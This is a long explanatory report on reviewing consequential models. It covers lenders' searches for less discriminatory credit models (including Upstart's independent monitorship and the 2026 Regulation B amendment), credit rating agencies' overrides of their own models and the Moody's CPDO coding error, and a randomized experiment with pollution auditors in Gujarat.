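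The developer's records of rejected candidates would also help, because they show how widely the firm looked. A reviewer should read them with some care, since a firm that searched honestly will often have rejected a model that later turns out to be fairer. In Laufer and colleagues' tests on income data, the random forest that looked fairest during the search was also the fairest on new data only 30% to 37% of the time.

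## Who decides whether the alternative is good enough

A less discriminatory credit model usually scores slightly worse than the baseline on the lender's own measure of accuracy, because the developers chose the baseline for its high score on that measure. Someone at the lender then has to decide the most accuracy the firm will give up, which is called its performance tolerance. US courts and regulators have never set a figure for this limit, so a lender can search diligently, find a fairer model and still reject it over a tiny difference in accuracy.

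### Testing procedures at every lender

The best evidence on how lenders decide comes from Black and colleagues, who approached more than 100 people, partly through their own professional networks, and interviewed 35 from dozens of organisations. All the interviewees from lenders covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for complying with it, and nearly all thought regulators expected them to test their models. Firms first sort models by risk. A model that approves or prices loans gets a full disparate impact analysis, while one further removed from the customer gets less scrutiny. Reviewers also check the models' inputs. A former regulator described green, yellow and red lists, with red inputs banned.

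A firm can have a procedure and still not test much. One bank's lawyer said the bank often skips the statistical test when a model uses ordinary credit data, partly because staff don't know what they would change. Another institution compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's past rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not make the disparities worse. A model can pass that check even if a fairer one exists, because the check does not involve looking for one.

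Examiners influenced both whether firms tested and what they tested. Firms concentrated on race and sex and did little about other protected characteristics. An engineer said this was because they believed regulators were satisfied. One lawyer's firm documented its searches for alternatives to show examiners it had done the work. A participant who knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and did not expect any until the law required it.

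Thirty-five interviews cannot show how common any practice is, and people recruited through researchers' networks may come from firms that take discrimination more seriously than most. The researchers relied on what participants told them, so they have no count of the alternatives that executives accepted or rejected. They also note that participants' views have probably changed since the interviews because federal policy has changed.

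### Firms that accept no loss

Executives can reject an alternative, and the business side of the firm also decides what counts as an acceptable one. Black and colleagues found that firms nearly always decide case by case how much accuracy they will give up. Staff argue over this question, which one vendor called "the source of half of my misery in life". Those who manage model risk, the subject of SR 26-2, tend to want to lose as little accuracy as possible, while fair lending staff will accept a small loss if it narrows the gap between groups.

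Some firms reject alternatives that perform even slightly worse than the baseline. One vendor described modellers who would turn down an alternative that scored 0.49 when their baseline scored 0.50 on the KS statistic, which measures how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. Another vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, although that amounts to ranking one pair of borrowers in a million differently. The former regulator knew of several companies that accepted no loss of performance and justified this by their interest in profit. By contrast, a few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the baseline's performance.

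Two vendors thought the strict firms were inconsistent. A lender may let a live model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet reject an alternative that would reduce a disparate impact with a much smaller loss of performance. The two cases differ somewhat, since the lender tolerates the decline to save the cost of retraining, and an alternative that starts out worse may decline as well. Even so, a lender that does nothing about a 5% decline will struggle to show that a 0.1% decline would hurt its business.

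Several participants wanted regulators to set a figure, which would end many of these arguments. But a single figure could be too strict for one kind of lender and too lax for another, and firms might treat it as the most they ever had to give up. The lack of detailed rules had also let firms experiment. One engineer's firm had adopted a form of adversarial debiasing, which the engineer found far more effective than dropping inputs one at a time.

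### Model builders who cannot see the results

Lenders that keep data on race from their model builders sometimes keep the test results from them too. An engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model did badly, the testers would tell the builders to change it without letting them see the analysis. The builders then had to guess at a fix and send the model back for another test.

Having separate teams build a model and look for fairer alternatives was tolerable when a new version took little work. One vendor said that with machine learning, this requires two complete modelling teams. Alternatives also arrive late, after the builders have finished a model that the business wants to launch, and any further delay makes the fairer model harder to choose. One engineer left a company partly because its fair lending staff would hardly talk to the modellers. Some firms have begun to let one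 team do both jobs, but the team tests for disparate impact only after it has finished its most accurate model.

### Upstart and its monitor

Almost all of these decisions happen in private, but Upstart is an exception. Its machine-learning model assesses personal loan applicants for banks and investors, using unusual data such as which college an applicant attended. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that lenders such as Upstart could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, and several senators wrote to the company.

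In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, though no law or court order required it. The firm worked with statistical consultants and had access to Upstart's data, but it could only make recommendations.

Criticism from campaigners and senators led Upstart to change its deployed model before the testing began. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group counted on average as equal to the rest.

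The monitor then looked at approvals. Upstart's model predicts whether each applicant will default or repay early and uses the prediction to set an interest rate. Upstart declines the applicant if that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of the monitor's four reports, found an approval gap between Black and white applicants large enough to require a search for alternatives. The monitor never published the exact impact ratio, but said it was below the monitor's threshold of 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, so it did not show that Upstart had broken the law, and the monitor said that such gaps are common in credit models.

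The gap remained in early 2022. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), describes a search through many combinations of inputs and settings, and examines two of the resulting models closely. Upstart measures its model by an error score, where lower is better, and the monitor was willing to accept an increase of up to 10 points.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
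|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the approval gap. Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error score was outside the limit. Relman Colfax concluded that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's own model predicts perfectly, and they leave out people it wrongly rejects, so the real loss from Model 2 could well have been smaller. Upstart would have gained at first, because it earns a fee on each loan, but disappointed banks and investors might then have taken their money elsewhere.

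Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished the analysis. The monitor did not want to recommend an alternative to a model that was no longer in use, so it recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to its current model and to later updates. The parties had also agreed on cumbersome safeguards for confidential data, which made the testing much slower than it would have been inside the company. Any outside reviewer of a frequently updated model faces the same risk, since the company may replace the model during a year-long review.

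According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the recommendations by the end of the monitorship. The company improved the disparate impact tests it runs before every update, and it searches for alternatives whenever a group's ratio is below 0.90. It accepted the monitor's other conditions for a good alternative, such as not creating a serious new gap for another group. It also limited its model's use of inputs that reveal that an applicant is 62 or older.

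Upstart said it had developed a better search method based on adversarial debiasing, but because of the operating cost, it planned to use the method only when the disparate impact ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor wanted Upstart to use it whenever the ratio fell below 0.90.

Upstart rejected the recommendation on performance tolerance, refusing to adopt an alternative just because its error score was within the monitor's range. Relman Colfax warned that a firm that insists on equal performance will rarely or never adopt a less discriminatory model, and that even elaborate testing then risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. The final report does not identify any alternative model that Upstart put into use. The monitorship clearly improved Upstart's procedures, but there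 is much less evidence that it changed who got a loan.

### The same alternative under two tests

The dispute over tolerance is partly statistical. Both sides used a kind of test in which an analyst divides past loans into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has served as the test. Suppose two models get the following invented accuracy scores, where higher is better.

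| Part used for testing | Baseline | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.676 | 0.673 | −0.003 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.685 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.699 | −0.001 |
| 4 | 0.712 | 0.705 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 0.718 | −0.004 |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.696 | −0.004 |
| Standard error | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The standard error shows roughly how much an average would vary if the analyst repeated the test on other data. The monitor's method uses an interval of one standard error on either side of the baseline's average, from 0.692 to 0.708. A repeat of the test would produce an average in that range about 68% of the time. The alternative's average of 0.696 is inside the interval, so the monitor would accept it.

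Upstart's method uses the last column. The average difference is −0.004 and its standard error is 0.001, so the alternative is four standard errors worse than the baseline. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so Upstart would reject the alternative.

The two standard errors differ because some parts of the data are harder to predict than others. Both models do badly on part 1 and well on part 5. Comparing the models on the same part removes that variation and leaves a small, consistent disadvantage for the alternative.

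Upstart is therefore right that the alternative is less accurate. It compares models in the same way when it decides whether to update its own, and it called the monitor's approach statistically unsound. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart also argued that a traditional bank may be able to accept some loss of accuracy, but that its own business depends on offering the best predictions it can to banks and investors, who are very sensitive to credit risk. A small disadvantage also costs more when it recurs every year than when it comes and goes at random.

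The monitor asked whether the loss was large enough to matter, given how much performance varies anyway. It argued that Upstart had implicitly accepted any result within the interval by deploying the baseline. It supported this with a test on later loans. An alternative trained on loans from before December 2018 scored 8.9 points worse than its baseline on other loans from the same period. On loans from early 2019, it scored only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five parts. This is suggestive, but the alternative had some benefit of hindsight because the analysts had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs it should drop. They also tested a simplified version of Upstart's model. In a separate test, Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at identifying people who would default.

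Each method can give odd results. The monitor's tolerance depends on how much testing the firm does. Relman Colfax calculated that the limit would shrink from 10 points to about 5 with Upstart's own procedure, which uses at least 15 test results, although it thought a 5-point limit was probably too narrow. Under Upstart's method, with enough data, even a tiny loss can rule out an alternative. If the standard error of the difference fell to 0.0001, Upstart would reject an alternative that was 0.0003 worse.

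A firm could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large a loss would matter to its business. Relman Colfax says some lenders already do this, for example by ruling out any alternative that lowers the KS statistic by more than 5%. The monitor thought a court was likely to support its approach but admitted that it could side with Upstart.

### The cost of changing the model

An executive who cares only about money will change the model when

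*C* < *p* × *F*

where *C* is the cost of changing to the alternative, *p* is the chance of a penalty for keeping the baseline, and *F* is the size of that penalty. *C* includes the profit lost to lower accuracy as well as the work of validating and launching the new model. If the change costs $1 million and the firm sees a 5% chance of a $30 million penalty, the expected penalty is $1.5 million and the firm changes the model. If the chance is 2%, the expected penalty is $600,000 and it keeps the baseline.

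Better search methods lower *C* by finding alternatives that lose less accuracy. Routine examinations raise *p*, because the regulator looks at the model even if no customer complains. A rare lawsuit with huge damages can have the same expected cost as a frequent examination with modest consequences, but the people Black and colleagues interviewed worried more about the examination.

A lender that never searched for a fairer model would have had little to show an examiner, but one that found such a model and wrote a memo explaining why it was too costly had already removed much of the risk of a penalty. Examiners could therefore give lenders a reason to search without giving them a reason to adopt what they found. This would explain how some firms could refuse any loss of accuracy while under active supervision. One engineer said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a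 search, mostly to satisfy the regulator.

Money influences the decision, but fair lending staff also appealed to their colleagues' consciences. One asked whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the firm was doing. Staff who rely on such appeals can easily lose the argument when the fairer model costs more.

### What the Regulation B amendment does to the sum

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all kinds of consumer and business credit. From 1977 the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning liability for disparate impact, but since 21 July 2026 it has stated that the Act does not provide for one. The CFPB can still pursue intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race.

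The following invented figures show the effect on a lender that makes personal loans in several states, assuming that the CFPB no longer penalises disparate impact and that private lawsuits under ECOA become half as likely to succeed.

| Source of penalty | Expected cost before | Expected cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Federal examination or enforcement | 30% × $5m = $1.5m | $0 |
| Private lawsuit | 1% × $50m = $0.5m | 0.5% × $50m = $0.25m |
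| State action | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m |
| Total | $2.5m | $0.75m |

Before the amendment, this lender would adopt any alternative that cost less than $2.5 million; now the limit is $750,000. An alternative that costs nothing is still worth adopting, but the lender has less reason to pay for the search that would find one.

Federal pressure had begun to fall before July. Black and colleagues describe an earlier memo in which the CFPB said it would not base bias assessments or enforcement solely on statistical evidence. They say this essentially ended the agency's reviews of possible disparate impact, since these reviews start from statistics. The agency needed no new law or regulation to make this change. Supervision depends heavily on officials' discretion, so a new administration can weaken it quickly.

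The amendment may also raise *C*. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, the new official commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic if the lender intends to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic. This does not obviously cover choosing between two ordinary models by their impact ratios, but a cautious lawyer might worry that such a choice is intended to "advantage" a group, particularly now that the regulation no longer gives lenders a reason to narrow the gap. During the consultation, some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders could still lawfully use techniques such as proxy analysis to check their compliance.

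### The legal argument

The CFPB explains its reasoning in the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under several other laws, including the Fair Housing Act in 2015, partly because those laws refer to the effects of an action. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds no similar wording in it. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on reports by congressional committees.

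The CFPB also argued that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies, which ECOA is meant to prevent, and could discourage cheaper or more innovative methods. It questioned whether disparate impact liability is constitutional but did not try to settle the issue. In April 2025 an executive order had directed federal agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible.

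The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Some critics pointed out that in the 2015 case the Court allowed disparate impact claims under a Fair Housing Act provision that also has no wording about effects. Others noted that ECOA requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that violations can be unintentional. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. NCLC adds that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, its first decision on disparate impact.

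Supporters replied that committee reports are not law, and that these reports came two years after Congress wrote ECOA's central prohibition. They also said that only one federal appeals court had directly decided that ECOA covers disparate impact, while others had only assumed it. The lack of explicit wording about effects weakens the critics' case. But the 2015 decision and almost 50 years of consistent regulation count against the CFPB's reading, and the clause on punitive damages fits it poorly.

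The courts will ultimately decide, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether the courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 to have the rule struck down, before the October lawsuit by two other organisations. Relman Colfax, the former monitor of Upstart, is among the firms representing the Alliance.

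### What other law remains

Mortgage lenders have the strongest reasons to keep looking for alternatives. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and loans secured by one. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but, as NCLC points out, borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims because the Supreme Court has held that the Act itself allows them.

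That Act does not cover most credit cards, car loans or personal loans, including much of what Upstart's model is used for. Borrowers with these loans can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA, but they first have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong. Otherwise they depend on state law. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, but not all of these laws cover disparate impact. NCLC considers the laws in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York strong, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be illegal there.

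One commenter told the CFPB that banks' compliance programmes would hardly change, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring claims. This is plausible for a large bank that uses one model nationwide, since it may be simplest to meet the strictest state's requirements everywhere. A lender that operates only in states with weaker laws faces much less legal risk if it keeps its baseline model.

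## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Upstart's monitor publicly criticised the company's refusal to give up any accuracy. A reviewer hoping for another contract from the same firm has a reason to be milder. New York employers hire their own bias auditors, but much of the best evidence on this arrangement comes from credit ratings.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default, and those of BBB or above count as "investment grade". The issuer (the company, government or fund borrowing the money) usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Regulators long gave these opinions legal weight. In 1936, the OCC banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, account for 94% of outstanding US-registered ratings, according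 to staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025).

An agency is therefore a paid reviewer of other people's debts, and the law now requires reviews of the agency's own models as well.

### From a model to a rating

The most revealing cases involve collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which use investors' money to buy a pool of loans, bonds or other debts. Investors receive notes of different seniority, called tranches. Holders of the junior tranches absorb the first losses, so a senior tranche can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. Investors accept lower interest on an AAA tranche, so the bank that arranges the CDO has a reason to make that tranche as large as possible.

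Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, explain how a rating agency decides how large a CDO's AAA tranche can be. Analysts estimate how likely each debt in the pool is to default, how much investors would recover, and how strongly defaults tend to coincide. A program then simulates the pool thousands of times. Fitch's limit on the probability that an AAA tranche would default over seven years was 0.08%, or eight runs in 10,000. If the pool loses more than 30% of its value in only eight of 10,000 runs, the model supports an AAA tranche worth 70% of the pool. The bank must also show, with its own cash flow simulations, that AAA investors would still be paid in full after a 30% loss, even in the worst of dozens of scenarios for interest rates and the timing of defaults.

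A committee of analysts then decides the rating and may depart from the model. The agencies disclosed that their committees also considered the CDO manager's experience, the legal documents and any insurance. These factors can affect the risk, so departing from the model was not improper in itself.

The bank had several ways to influence its rating. Agencies gave banks free access to their software, so a bank could try out different pools and tranche sizes before asking for a rating. The prospectus typically made minimum ratings from particular agencies a condition of the sale. If the bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to a competitor.

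### When committees overrode the model

Griffin and Tang obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including its model's output for each. They built a simple simulation, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency model's, which suggests that the agency's model was fairly conventional. But the correlation between the AAA share that the agency's model supported and the share that the agency granted was only 0.49.

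The agency granted a larger AAA tranche than its model supported in 84% of cases. On average, the model supported AAA for about 63% of a CDO, and the agency added 12 percentage points. It added the most to the CDOs that looked worst in the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share in the model, the agency raised the average share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model supported about 85%, it added almost nothing. These additions made AAA tranches more similar in size across very different pools.

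The larger the addition, the more severely the agency tended to downgrade the CDO later. If the committees had used good information that the model lacked, the CDOs with large additions should have done at least as well as the others. Insurance, the manager's experience and other likely reasons did not explain the additions either. The published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012), reaches the same conclusions.

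The agency had also relaxed its limit on default risk. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA. This enlarged the AAA tranche by about 2.7 percentage points, less than the committees' additions did. With both departures combined, the AAA tranches had, on average, only the protection that the agency's standards required for BBB. The working paper estimates that correct ratings would have cut the value of the 916 CDOs by about $86 billion.

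Smaller AAA tranches might not have been safe, since the model's assumptions about house prices and coinciding defaults may also have been wrong. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in the sample had survived. But a validator who examined only the model would have found a fairly standard simulation and missed how the committees used it.

### Shopping and catering

Issuers can obtain generous ratings in two ways. In rating shopping, every agency sticks to its standards and the issuer picks the most favourable opinion. In rating catering, an agency loosens its standards to win the business. Requiring issuers to disclose every opinion they seek would make shopping harder but do little about catering, because the unfavourable opinion never gets written.

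*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested the two explanations. If issuers were only shopping, a CDO that two agencies had rated AAA should have been safer than a CDO with one such rating. Investors seem to have believed that notes with two ratings were safer, because they accepted lower interest on them. But across 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them.

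The researchers had both agencies' inputs for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default risk for the same CDO differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would coincide differed by 57.2%. In a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. The published ratings showed little of this disagreement. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% of the capital was rated AAA by both.

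The agencies reached agreement by moving towards each other's more lenient results. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7% to its own model's figure. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5%. Later, the agency that had originally seen more risk in a CDO's pool tended to downgrade the CDO further. The regressions only approximate how the agencies affected each other, but the later downgrades are hard to explain if the additions reflected better information.

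Testimony from Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, fits the same account. He told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker on that deal brought in another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by contrast, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches of CDOs backed by mortgage bonds and similar securities were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 if only one agency had rated them. This suggests that issuers shopped for ratings. Griffin and colleagues point out that these data end before many of the downgrades. Shopping and catering can also coexist, because an agency has little reason to cater to an issuer that cannot go elsewhere.

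A second reviewer gives little protection if the client chooses both. Since 2013, EU law has nevertheless required issuers that want a rating for a structured product, such as a collateralized debt obligation, to hire at least two rating agencies.

### The coding error at Moody's

In 2007, Moody's found a fault in its model for rating constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), new products that used borrowed money to bet that large companies would not default. It corrected the model within weeks but left the ratings unchanged. Moody's had begun rating CPDOs in 2006 and gave the first one Aaa, its equivalent of AAA.

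In January 2007 an analyst in New York investigated why an investment bank's model produced different results from Moody's. The analyst found a coding error in Moody's model that had raised its output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for CPDOs from 11 issuers. These notes were worth just under $1 billion. A notch is one step on the rating scale, and three notches separate Aaa from Aa3, the lowest rating in the Aa range.

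Moody's corrected the code on 12 February. A committee in Europe was responsible for the ratings, and SEC (2010) quotes an e-mail in which one member proposed to minimise the effect on ratings rather than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". On 27 April the committee voted against any downgrade. Most of the notes were performing well, so its members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also worried about bad publicity over another of Moody's methods, about investors who had relied on the ratings, and about proving a competitor right. Moody's rules forbade committees to consider such things.

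The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions and not mentioning the error. Investors learned of the error in May from the *Financial Times*. Moody's then investigated and dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure it had jurisdiction over decisions made in Europe.

In this review, someone noticed a discrepancy, traced it to the code and had the code repaired, but the ratings that investors relied on stayed too high for almost another year.

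### What the law added after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 left issuers free to choose and pay their rating agencies, but required more checks on them. Each agency must maintain effective internal controls over how it determines ratings, and its board must oversee those controls. Under SEC rules, the board must also approve the agency's methods. The agency must publish a notice if it finds a significant error in a method and the error could change current ratings. It must record the reason when its rating of an asset-backed security differs materially from the result of a model that played a substantial part in the rating. These rules would have applied directly to the CPDO error and the CDO additions.

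The Act also introduced look-back reviews. If an analyst leaves to work for an issuer, or for a bank that arranges its securities, the agency must check whether that conflict of interest influenced ratings the analyst worked on in the year before leaving, and revise them if necessary. These reviews address an analyst's incentive to please a possible future employer, but not the agency's own incentive to keep a client.

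Congress also ordered the SEC to study a system in which an independent body, instead of the issuer, would assign rating agencies to structured products. The SEC delivered its report in December 2012, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page, but did not set up such a system.

In the EU, a credit rating agency must use rigorous, systematic methods and validate them against past experience, including by back-testing. A review function independent of the staff who produce ratings must regularly examine the methods. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the agencies and can fine them or withdraw their registration.

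Back-testing is a weak check on the highest ratings because defaults should be rare. Suppose an agency has rated 100 tranches AAA, and the true risk of default for each over seven years is 0.8%, ten times Fitch's limit. If defaults are independent, there is still a 45% chance (0.992^100) that none will default in that time, and the agency could then pass the test. Defaults actually cluster, so the results might look excellent for years and then get much worse in a recession.

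### What the examiners found

SEC staff examine every registered credit rating agency at least once a year, but Congress bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. ESMA is under a similar restriction. Examiners can therefore find that an agency departed from its method, but they cannot order it to use a better one.

Credit rating agencies have often departed from their methods and procedures. The first examinations under Dodd-Frank found apparent failures to follow them, according to Cooley's *SEC Staff Issues Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs)*. In 2018, one large agency told examiners that it had handled too many transactions to review the terms of each one properly. It also found documents missing and withdrew a significant number of ratings because it lacked sufficient information, according to ThinkAdvisor's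 *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018). Those withdrawals changed what investors saw, an effect that few reviews in other industries have had.

The staff report of January 2025 lists 25 numbered findings at eight of the ten registered agencies, mostly concerning their work in 2023. The staff considered three of them serious enough to undermine the quality or objectivity of ratings, or possibly to involve fraud:

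- An analyst at a large agency voted on an issuer's rating while owning its securities.
- A medium-sized agency had failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower, although several committees had reviewed the rating.
- A senior employee involved in sales at a small agency discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings, and the agency hurriedly called a committee meeting to do so. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings.

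Among the lesser findings, one large agency still had no policy for promptly publishing notice of every kind of significant error in its methods, more than 15 years after the CPDO affair. It also had not recorded why one rating differed from its model's result, and the agency's own review found other gaps in its records. A medium-sized agency had adjusted a number beyond the range its published method allowed and kept no explanation.

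The staff concluded that agencies had dealt appropriately with most earlier recommendations, usually by changing policies, controls or computer systems, or by adding staff. These changes may prevent bad ratings, but the report does not include the number of ratings that changed. The 2022 examination found that one small agency had issued a rating without obtaining and analysing all the important facts, and the agency had still not fixed this problem.

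The strongest evidence that oversight changed ratings is the SEC's action against Moody's over the models it used for US mortgage securities from 2010 to 2013. Moody's got the models from another company in its group and did not apply its own controls to them. It eventually corrected more than 650 ratings on securities worth over $49 billion, partly because of errors in the models, according to SEC (2018). In 54 cases it had not recorded why its final rating differed materially from the model's. Moody's neither admitted nor denied the charges, but it agreed to pay $15 million and hire an independent consultant to assess and improve its controls. It paid another $1.25 million over 26 ratings that used the standard symbols inconsistently.

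Those corrections reached investors, but the penalties came about five years after the period in question. The SEC had already warned Moody's about its duty to have controls, and it could act because Moody's had failed to control and document its models. The SEC would have found it much harder to penalise Moody's for a poor model that was carefully documented and consistently used.

### Whether ratings became more accurate

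In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no sign that the ratings had become more accurate or informative. Agencies rated companies lower and gave more low ratings to those that did not go on to default. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The researchers concluded that agencies had become more cautious to protect their reputations, since critics rarely blame an agency for being too pessimistic.

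A comparison of this kind depends heavily on the economy. Suppose an agency gives 100 companies a low rating, and ten default in a recession but only two in a recovery. The share of false warnings rises from 90% to 98%, even though the agency has not changed its method. Researchers can adjust for economic conditions, but the years around 2010 were so unusual that the adjustment may not be enough. In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, deHaan (2017) reached the more favourable conclusion that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, although investors relied on them less. Neither study settles whether CDO ratings, which had failed so badly, improved.

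The same question has come up again in private credit, where investment funds and other non-banks lend directly to companies. Agencies often disclose ratings of these loans only to the issuer and selected investors. *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (The Royal Gazette, 2026) describes a study's finding that ratings behind a growing part of this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk. KBRA, which issues many private ratings, reports that they have been about as stable as its public ones (96.1% and 96% on its own measure). But a rating can be stable because the agency has not corrected it, as Moody's CPDO ratings were for most of 2007.

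One proposed remedy is to have investors pay for ratings. Griffin and colleagues cite research that found issuer-paid corporate ratings less accurate and timely than investor-paid ones. But investors can also benefit from a generous rating. US insurers, which are prominent users of private ratings, need less capital for a highly rated investment. State insurance regulators have begun to rely less on the agencies. In August 2024 they adopted a procedure for replacing an unreasonable rating with their own assessment when they set an insurer's capital requirement. An issuer can still buy a high rating, but that rating may not reduce the capital the insurer needs.

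### An experiment with pollution auditors

Studies of ratings cannot easily isolate the effect of who chooses and pays, because nobody assigns agencies to issuers at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomized experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and competition pushed fees so low that auditors could hardly afford to take all the measurements properly.

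Working with the regulator, the researchers divided several hundred factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For two years, the other group had a new one with four main changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory's auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent teams returned to some of the factories, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
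- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the audit matched those repeat measurements.

The researchers also commissioned independent measurements at factories under the old system, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Most of these false reports disappeared under the new system.

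The factories with the new audits also cut their emissions, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. The average reduction was modest compared with the differences in pollution between factories, but evaluations of mandated reviews rarely measure this kind of result. The pollution limits had not changed, but the regulator, which could order a factory to close, now received more honest reports.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the second group got all four. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups. Random assignment prevents a factory from rewarding a lenient auditor with another contract, and central payment stops it from withholding the fee. But an auditor could still save money by inventing readings, or accept a bribe, and only the repeat measurements would catch that. The fixed fee may have helped just by covering the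 cost of proper work. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so comparing the two years gives weak evidence of its effect, but auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real.

A government that copied only the central pool might not get the same result. Many models are also harder to recheck than factory chimneys. A second team can measure a factory's smoke within weeks, but it takes years to learn whether a seven-year credit rating was accurate. Reviewers of lending or hiring models could repeat each other's calculations on the same data, but paying them for accuracy would require an agreed right answer.

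### Does reputation keep paid reviewers honest?

Defenders of issuer payment argue that an agency would be foolish to sacrifice its reputation for one client's fee, because issuers pay for ratings only if investors trust them. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds give this argument some support. Between 1920 and 2008, about 88% of companies with an AAA rating from Moody's still had it a year later. Griffin and Tang also cite a study that found corporate ratings became more accurate and timely after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, when agencies faced heavy criticism.

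S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that the direct evidence of misconduct was thin, mainly a few embarrassing e-mails out of more than two million. Their statistics show that ratings departed from the model in a harmful direction, but do not show what the committee members intended.

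Reputation is a weaker restraint when mistakes take years to appear. Suppose lenient ratings bring an agency an extra $50 million a year for five years, with a 20% chance of a scandal that costs it $600 million. The agency gains $250 million and expects to lose $120 million, so leniency is profitable. These figures are invented, but CDOs created a similar incentive because the fees were immediate, outsiders could not easily check the ratings, and the losses came later.

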